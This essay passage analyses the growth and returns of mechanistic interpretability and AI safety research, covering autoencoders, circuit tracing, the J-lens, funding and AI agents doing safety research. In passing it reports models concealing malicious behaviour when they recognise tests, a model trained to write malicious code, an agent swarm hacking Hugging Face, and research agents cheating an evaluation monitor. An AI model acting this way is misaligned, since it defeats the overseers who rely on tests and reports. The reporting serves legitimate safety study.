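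Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences:

| Year | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | All papers | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 11 |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 19 |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 51 |

According to one study, mechanistic interpretability could reach 300–500 papers a year by 2027. The field passed the study's test for topics about to take off, but only 27% of the topics that passed the same test in 2022 went on to triple.

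Counts of mechanistic interpretability publications depend heavily on the definition and sources used. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a Web of Science search that found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a collection of about 13,000 studies, but it uses a much broader definition and includes some blog posts.

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in 2024. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called it a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy. A second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2025 that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in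 five years. Researchers also no longer work in only one or two places. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), came from more than a dozen companies, universities and nonprofits.

### What the researchers share

The field's first shared input was a vocabulary. A feature is something a network represents, such as a dog's ear or a French word. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they carry out a task. Superposition is the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons.

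Two neurons, for example, can store three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0), and anyone who knows the three directions can identify it. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0), so the arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. It also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, since the first neuron responds to all three features. Researchers who understood this could stop trying to label neurons one by one and look for directions instead.

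The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding those directions. It is a small neural network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Suppose the activity at some point is a list of 4,000 numbers, *x*. The autoencoder calculates the strengths of, say, 16,000 features, *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

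‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, so most of the 16,000 strengths are zero for any given input. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and guess what it represents. They don't specify the features in advance, so the autoencoder might reveal something they hadn't thought of.

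In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 of these autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Making it took about 15% as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, far more than most university groups could afford. TransformerLens, a free software library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, lets researchers read or change a language model's internal activity with a few lines of code. Previously, each group would have had to write its own software to do this. On Neuronpedia, a public website, anyone can type in a sentence and see which features it activates.

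Training programmes pass on the skills. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team for language models, also mentors researchers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety. He has about 50 former scholars, according to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*.

Common benchmarks came later. For some time, researchers mainly judged an autoencoder by how well it reconstructed a model's activity using few features, which is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to whether the autoencoder is useful. SAEBench, a shared set of tests, includes more practical tasks. One measures whether an autoencoder can help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Other researchers had devised that test for an earlier study, which had disappointing results.

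Some direct evidence of reuse comes from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed autoencoders for chat conversations and found that adapting the ones in Gemma Scope worked about as well as training new ones. Most of the original cost was therefore a fixed cost that later projects could avoid. It is harder to say how much sooner newcomers can publish because of the tools or training programs. The number of graduates doesn't measure this, as was also true of the phage group's summer course.

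### The 2025 tests

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing. The method replaces parts of a model with a more readable substitute, built on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, and draws an attribution graph of how features influenced one another while the model answered a prompt. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. When they asked how it had added two numbers, it described the standard method of carrying the one, but the graph showed that it had estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately.

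These results built directly on earlier work with autoencoders. The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic released the software two months later.

Smith and colleagues reported much less encouraging results in the same month. They tested whether autoencoders could beat simpler methods at a task people already cared about, detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen.

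| Classifier | Fits the training data? | On new datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (a weighted sum of the model's activity) | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | No | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Yes | Distinctly worse |

Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also found that linear probes did worse on the autoencoders' reconstructions than on the original activity, so the reconstructions had probably lost information the task needed. The autoencoders did help them find mistakes in their data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, though they thought they could have found these without autoencoders.

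In 2024 Google DeepMind's team named scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals. After these tests, the team gave fundamental autoencoder research a lower priority. It no longer expected autoencoders to transform the field, though it didn't dismiss them altogether.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising early results had repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison. They also noted that researchers had published few negative results. If other groups had stopped after promising early results, the published record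 would have made autoencoders look more useful than they were.

These two projects aren't fully independent, because Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team and Kantamneni and Engels did their work as his MATS scholars. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also supports their conclusion. It tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known, and the method recovered only 9% of them. The method may do better or worse on real models, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

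Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought Google DeepMind's test was poor. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe, because the test depended on a separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He expected interpretability to be most useful where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no labelled data that isolates it. In one such case, he and his colleagues had stopped a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's occupations, without using data labelled by gender.

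Marks's argument is a good reason not to judge the field by a single task. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well for his own example. Someone replying to him also doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since people could spend the same effort on collecting the missing data. Marks also thought that when a simple method that doesn't involve interpretability beats an autoencoder, this usually counts against interpretability as a whole, not just against autoencoders.

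### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had been disappointed by the progress of "ambitious" attempts, including their own, to reverse-engineer models thoroughly. They now start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first. One such task is to discover the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one.

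The favourite example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers can investigate this with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activations or subtracting one from them. If suppressing the model's recognition of tests makes it behave worse, its good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. Nanda reports that simple steering worked better here than complex methods.

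Nanda has also become enthusiastic about probes, which he described to 80,000 Hours as a simple, boring technique that actually worked. His team thinks they could cheaply monitor AI systems for unsafe behaviour. But how much credit the field should get for them is debatable. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if it is only used as a classifier, and language researchers were already using probes before the Circuits articles. If probes turn out to be the most useful result of studying the inside of models, much of the benefit will have required little of the work done since 2020.

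That work may still have helped indirectly by training people. Google DeepMind's team found that the skills and tools of mechanistic interpretability transferred well to other safety problems.

### The 2026 workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reported the strongest recent result in the field's favour. It introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if they never appear in its output.

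The J-lens estimates how a tiny change in the activity at each layer of a model would alter the model's tendency to produce each word, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over a thousand texts so that the result didn't depend on one context, which gave them a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. They read the model's activity at any point by listing the words whose directions matched it best.

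The words often matched unspoken steps in the model's reasoning. As it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced "ant" with "spider" inside the model, its answer for the animal's number of legs changed from six to eight. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it was processing a Spanish text, it identified the language as French but kept writing in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compared these representations to the global workspace in neuroscientific theory, which makes a small amount of information available to the whole brain.

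They also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when the model seemed to recognise a test, and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". This is encouraging, although the fault had been planted deliberately.

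Nanda repeated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. In his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he called the evidence for some form of global workspace overwhelming, though he wasn't convinced of every detail. He planned to try the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. He expected it to be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help with a given investigation, but said the same of almost every existing interpretability technique.

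The lens also takes little computation. Nanda found that it worked well with just ten short texts of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) each. If a model's activity at each point is a list of 5,000 numbers, this means 50,000 passes through the model, or 6.4 million tokens. Google DeepMind trained each of the smaller Gemma Scope autoencoders on about 4 billion tokens. Others took up the method quickly. Neuronpedia hosts results for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* independently reproduced a small example.

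The workspace paper uses the field's shared ideas: it treats concepts as directions and assumes that only a few are active at a time. But the J-lens doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, the field's most expensive shared tool. The shared ideas therefore seem to have contributed more to the field's best result of 2026 than that tool did.

### What the critics say

Complaints about interpretability's usefulness began before the 2025 tests. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes a talk on the subject where someone asked what the point was and its author had no good answer.

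In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for much more work on interpretability. He hoped that within five to ten years it would provide something like an MRI scan for AI. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of investment had produced almost no returns. They described a series of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. In 2023, for example, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

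Hendrycks and Hiscott think the problem with mechanistic interpretability is its goal. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A simplified explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather study a model from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule. This involves finding broad patterns of activity linked to properties such as honesty and adjusting them.

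The compression argument works well against the hope of explaining a whole model at once, but it is weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time, since a doctor can find a broken bone without understanding everything about the patient. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already. The record of failure is also less clear than it looks, because some methods on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list, such as maps of which parts of an image influenced a decision, are usually classed as a separate kind of interpretability. Their preferred alternative, which Hendrycks helped to develop, has a lot in common with the probes and steering that Nanda's team now recommends. The two sides disagree less about which methods work today than about whether detailed reverse-engineering deserves much more money.

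Google DeepMind's team complained more narrowly that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders. Shared tools may have encouraged this. Once Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia existed, an autoencoder project was one of the easiest for a newcomer to start, and improving the standard reconstruction scores was an easy way to show progress. The effort made more sense while autoencoders still seemed likely to transform the field. Researchers would have struggled to know in advance that they wouldn't, and the free autoencoders later made this easier to find out.

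The crowding may already be easing. Barez and colleagues now divide the field into six lines of research, including how features form during training, whether models can report on their own workings, and how far AI can automate interpretability research. They still consider it an open question whether understanding models makes them safer.

### Did results grow faster than effort?

The number of conference papers rose almost eightfold between 2023 and 2025. Useful results are much harder to count. When Smith and colleagues looked for tasks where autoencoders clearly beat a fair alternative, they found only a few, mostly in niche or contrived settings. With so few successes, one more or one fewer would greatly change the growth rate. The record is equally consistent with returns that are about to increase and returns that will stay low.

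The growth in activity has explanations other than rising productivity. One is that AI research as a whole grew, especially research on language models. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 944 papers with a language-model keyword in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. If mechanistic interpretability had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 13 papers to about 51, just over half of the actual 100. Relabelling may explain some of the rest, since Barez and colleagues describe previously separate research communities coming together under the new name.

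Money from AI companies is another possible reason for the field's growth. Google paid for Gemma Scope, and Anthropic's researchers produced circuit tracing and the J-lens. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that the field's popularity comes more from the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers than from its results. Company funding doesn't make the tools less useful to outsiders, but it could keep the field growing regardless of its returns.

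Improvements in the models may matter most. Recent models can do several steps of reasoning before producing a word, so there is more for a method like the J-lens to find. Nanda noted that the logit lens, a simpler technique from 2020, can also detect the workspace, though less well and mostly in a model's later layers. Part of the 2026 discovery may therefore have required better models rather than better tools. Researchers could test this by running the J-lens on models from 2020, many of which are still available. If it finds little in them, much of the recent progress came from outside the field, as the computing power for neural networks once did.

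## Where AI safety sits on the curve

Interpretability is one part of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. The whole field is hard to place on a returns curve because estimates of effort are rough, people disagree about what counts as a result, and nobody has measured how results depend on effort.

### People and money

By one estimate, AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff grew from about 300 to 600, and governance, policy and advocacy staff from about 100 to 500. The estimator found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to judge how many staff worked on safety.

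This estimate counts people at AI safety organisations. It leaves out many academics who work on safety without calling it that, and probably some Chinese institutes. It also lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The figures for large companies are especially doubtful. The estimate lists 25 safety staff at OpenAI, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a separate count in March 2026 and found about 200 there, according to a summary by the website Mentat. Olson's count found 373 at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their employees, according to the same summary. Much of the gap presumably comes from different definitions of safety work.

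Funding is growing faster than staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, covers 13 funders. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. These totals count some money twice, because funders also give through one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving's own figures also show growth. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. According to Manifund, it committed $351 million in 2025.

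The technical headcount, by contrast, has grown by about 21% a year. If hiring can't keep up with funding, results per dollar will fall even if results per researcher don't.

Neither total shows where the field is on its curve. For 600 technical researchers and 21% annual growth, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives about 3,500 researcher-years of accumulated work. On the Hill curve with *n* = 3, that work would have produced 98% of the field's value if *K* were 1,000, but only 0.5% if *K* were 20,000. One reader thought the headcount graphs were starting to look like S-curves, but the estimator replied that the 2025 data were incomplete. The graphs also plot headcount over time, which doesn't measure the returns to research.

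### Signs to look for

Other evidence could help, though all of it can mislead.

| Evidence | If returns are increasing | If returns are diminishing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher | Rises as the field grows | Falls | Papers are easier to count than progress |
| Reuse of shared tools | New projects get cheaper or more ambitious | New projects are minor variations | Convenient tools spread even if they are poor |
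| Time before a newcomer contributes | Gets shorter | Gets longer | Quick results may be trivial |
| Vacancies and applicants | A few missing skills hold up everyone else | Good applicants outnumber useful projects | The same people apply everywhere |
| Demand on mentors | Each mentor makes several people productive | Mentoring displaces better research | Fast growth causes shortages at any size |
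| Duplicated projects | Rare, or useful as checks | Common and unplanned | Few people publish failures |
| Co-authorship | Separate groups join up and use each other's work | New links add little | Links show contact, not results |
| Adoption by developers | Each year's work gets more use | Most new work goes unused | Developers may adopt what sells |

The best data are on papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. If the technical headcount grew by 21% a year, safety papers per head rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

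That is hard to believe as a gain in productivity. Most of the authors probably aren't in the headcount. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 9,634 authors at twelve conferences whose papers in the sample were all about safety rather than ethics. About 87% of them had only one such paper. Many were presumably students or researchers from other areas.

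Measured growth also depends on how a safety paper is defined. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition than Silva and finds about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. That is a little more than a threefold rise in three years, compared with Silva's eightfold rise in two.

People also disagree about what these papers should achieve. Silva examined how safety research treats racial harm and found that only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definition of safety put most work on social bias under ethics. Still, someone who gives more weight to present discrimination than to future catastrophe would draw a much lower curve for the same papers. About 94% of the papers relied on automated metrics, and fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems, so the papers may add to knowledge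 without yet protecting anyone.

There is good evidence that researchers reuse tools. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) could study ten kinds of misbehaviour because other people had already built Petri, a free tool for auditing models, and public benchmarks for those misbehaviours. But nobody has compared the cost of similar projects before and after such tools existed.

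No one seems to have measured how long newcomers to AI safety take to contribute. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in the field, but that figure doesn't show how quickly they became useful. A better test would be to record how long people take to produce something another team uses, and compare those who started in 2021 with those who started in 2025.

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the field has more good people than it can use, because the same people may apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people apply to ten programmes with 30 places each, every programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but 30% of the people could get a place.

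AI safety organisations struggle to fill senior operations jobs, even when hundreds of people apply. A good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers. This kind of complementarity produces increasing returns, at least until someone fills the job.

Experienced researchers are also scarce. Fellowship programs expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If each fellow took up 30% of an experienced researcher's time for a year, as in the earlier example of a growing field, the programs would need 600 to 750 full-time mentors, at least as many as the field's entire technical headcount in 2025. Three-month fellowships would need only a quarter as many, but that would still be a large share of the field's senior people. Hiring managers say the shortage makes them look for recruits who can work with little supervision.

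There is no good count of duplicated projects. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. That is a high concentration, but hundreds of papers on one agenda could all address different questions.

Roytburg and Miller provide the best data on co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics, 83.1% of co-authorship links were within the same community. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But this figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random, so most of the concentration is not due to the divide between safety and ethics. Because they combined all the papers from 2020 to 2025 into one network, their results can't show whether safety researchers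 recently joined into one connected network, as researchers did in the fields Bettencourt and Kaiser studied.

The divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers may be keeping them from using each other's work. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability could help with the audits that ethics researchers want, and that ethics researchers' methods for consulting the public could help safety researchers decide which values a model should follow. If they are right, a few people who can work in both communities could contribute more than the same number of extra specialists.

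Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the clearest case of developers adopting safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and describes how it went from a safety topic to standard practice. But RLHF also made developers' products more useful, and they may be slower to adopt a method that only makes a model safer.

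### Different agendas, different curves

The next table compares staff at AI safety organisations in 2025 with the number of conference papers Silva found from 2020 to 2025. The categories don't match exactly. For example, the staff figure for interpretability includes all 40 technical safety staff listed at Anthropic.

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Papers, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 761 |
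| Dangerous-capability evaluations and audits | 100 | 24 |
| Control | 11 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 37 |
| Governance and policy | 489 (all non-technical work) | 21 |

Evaluations and control rank near the bottom of these agendas in papers per person. That measure may understate the work on evaluations, because evaluators mostly work for governments and AI companies and often publish their own reports instead of conference papers. Evaluations may well have had increasing returns, since a team that has built a test and arranged access to one model can test the next with less work, unless newer models are too capable for the test to measure.

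Control researchers look for ways to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Redwood Research, which has most of the staff in this row, recently received a two-year grant of more than $70 million. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI turned to Redwood after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A tiny agenda can therefore matter to a developer long before it has a large literature. But OpenAI's decision to turn to Redwood doesn't show that Redwood's methods would have prevented the hack.

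Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that tries to describe idealised agents mathematically. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found little new activity in it after 2021. In 2024 its oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved from technical research to communications and policy. Some people still want to do theoretical work. A small fund for research on corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown) had more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them. The size of agent foundations doesn't show whether the field never reached critical mass or whether more people would mostly have produced more definitions, as in memetics.

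Interpretability has many more people and shared tools, but its returns are hard to judge because it has so few clear practical successes. Funding is also a poor guide here. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but companies such as Google and Anthropic have paid for much of the work.

Returns to governance work can come in steps, because a bill that almost passes has no legal force. The work also has separate thresholds in different places, because a team that knows the European Union's institutions can't easily replace one in Washington, and some government jobs require citizenship. Five hundred people spread over many capitals might therefore still leave some capitals without a group large enough to be effective.

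### Three readings of the evidence

Few people have argued directly about where AI safety is on an S-curve, but several views imply a position.

80,000 Hours's general view is that returns might increase when a field is very small. AI safety, with 1,100 people, is far larger than that, so this view implies that it is past the steep part of the curve. On a logarithmic curve, growing from 400 people to 1,100 would cut the value of an extra person by 64%, though that person could still be well worth hiring if the stakes are high enough. The long lists of applicants and the crowding in a few research agendas are consistent with the field being past the steep part, but both would also occur in a field that had grown too fast to train everyone.

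MacAskill's advice to keep building on the existing infrastructure for AI work fits a field on the steep part of the curve. Large funders are acting as if they agree, but their growing budgets aren't evidence of increasing returns. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new AI safety organisations because, it said, transformative AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready. This would make safety research more valuable whatever the shape of the curve.

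AI safety may not have reached the steep part of the curve because the field still has critical gaps. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about hiring at Coefficient Giving, reports many gaps for which the funder hasn't had good applications, such as the need for specialised third-party auditors. If existing research can't do much good until someone fills these gaps, the steep part may be yet to come, though the post only argues for hiring more grantmakers. Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint that interpretability has produced almost no returns is also consistent with this view, but it is equally consistent with a curve that never gets steep.

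Someone who wants to train a model to be less deceptive can now start with published methods, free software and a public benchmark, so the slowest stage is probably over for that kind of work. It is much less clear whether an extra researcher adds more than the last one did. The answer could differ between a student writing another interpretability paper and an auditor several teams are waiting for.

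### A curve that moves

The field's curve may also change while people are working. Suppose safety researchers have put in 100 researcher-years and *K* is 100, so they have produced half of the possible value. If more capable models then bring new dangers that raise *K* to 200, the same work amounts to only 11% of the possible value. The inflection point also moves from 79 researcher-years to 159, so the field is now short of its steepest point, even though it has lost no researchers or knowledge.

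Agent foundations lost ground in a somewhat similar way. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, interest faded as large neural networks came to seem the most likely route to powerful AI, because the theory had little to do with how they work. Tests also become outdated. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days. Researchers could then need long, expensive experiments to learn what they used to learn from half an hour on one computer chip.

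Better models can also make the work easier, as they may have done for the J-lens.

### When AI systems do the research

Better models can do some of the safety research themselves. Chen and colleagues gave teams of AI agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small language model, tested them on three to five benchmarks, and shared the results with each other. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip.

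A method had to improve on every benchmark or it scored zero overall, and the study rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. The methods reduced bad behaviour but did not eliminate it.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The setup favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents were judged on the best of roughly 150 results. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

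An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, which would pay a researcher for less than a day. If critical mass means having enough people to try many methods, one person with a modest budget may now have it for problems like these.

Working together seemed to help the agents. In tests on sycophancy, they closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results, but only 17.1% when they couldn't. In another comparison, that share fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when they lacked a shared survey of earlier research. This looks like complementarity between artificial researchers, but each figure comes from a single run, and the two runs with nothing removed differed by about six points, as much as the apparent benefit of sharing results.

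Agents can also duplicate work on a large scale. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Converging on a method that works is sensible, but a thousand copies of one model are much less independent than a thousand people.

The experiment also depended on upfront work by people, who had defined each failure, built several tests for it and checked that the tests worked. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They warn that rare or unknown failures may have no benchmark, and that a researcher who wanted to cheat might manipulate the evaluation. In this study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

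Cheap AI agents lower the critical-mass threshold for problems with good tests, but may not lower it for finding and defining new problems. They also make headcount a less reliable measure of how much research a field does. Two fields with 50 people each could differ a hundredfold in research output, depending on how much of the work they can safely hand over to agents.

### What each reading implies

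| If the field is | A small donor should | A large funder should | A new researcher should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the steep part | Pool money, or help pay for something others are waiting for | Support an agenda until its basic tools are ready | Work on concepts, tools or tests, and expect few early results |
| On the steep part | Back a productive group that has room to grow | Expand quickly, and pay for mentors as well as researchers | Join a strong team and learn its methods |
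| Past the steep part | Look for neglected agendas, or compare other causes | Spread money more widely and pay for independent checks | Choose a less crowded agenda or a scarcer skill |

A gift of $10,000 is about 0.0005% of what the largest funders expect to give in 2026, so a small donor can do little to move the field along its curve. Small donors can do more by funding work that large funders find awkward to support. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants, closed in August 2026. According to Manifund, its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work. A donor who knows a capable person who needs one of these kinds of grant may have an advantage over a foundation, wherever the field is on the curve.

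Large funders have a different problem, a shortage of grantmakers. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. For them to give away $1.85 billion in a year, each would have to handle $31–62 million. Manifund's staff figures add up to about 140 people, including those in supporting roles, or about $13 million each. Another good grantmaker might therefore be worth more than another million dollars. If funders spend faster without hiring, they are likely to give more to organisations they already know, which could push crowded agendas further into diminishing returns and leave other gaps unfilled.

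A new researcher's choice of agenda probably matters more than the state of the field as a whole. Someone who likes working with people could become a research manager, a role that is hard to fill and doesn't require being a great researcher. For someone who prefers technical work, it is risky to spend years learning to make small improvements on an established benchmark, since AI agents can already do much of that work. Building a reliable test for a failure that nobody can yet measure would be harder, but it would give people and agents something new to work on.
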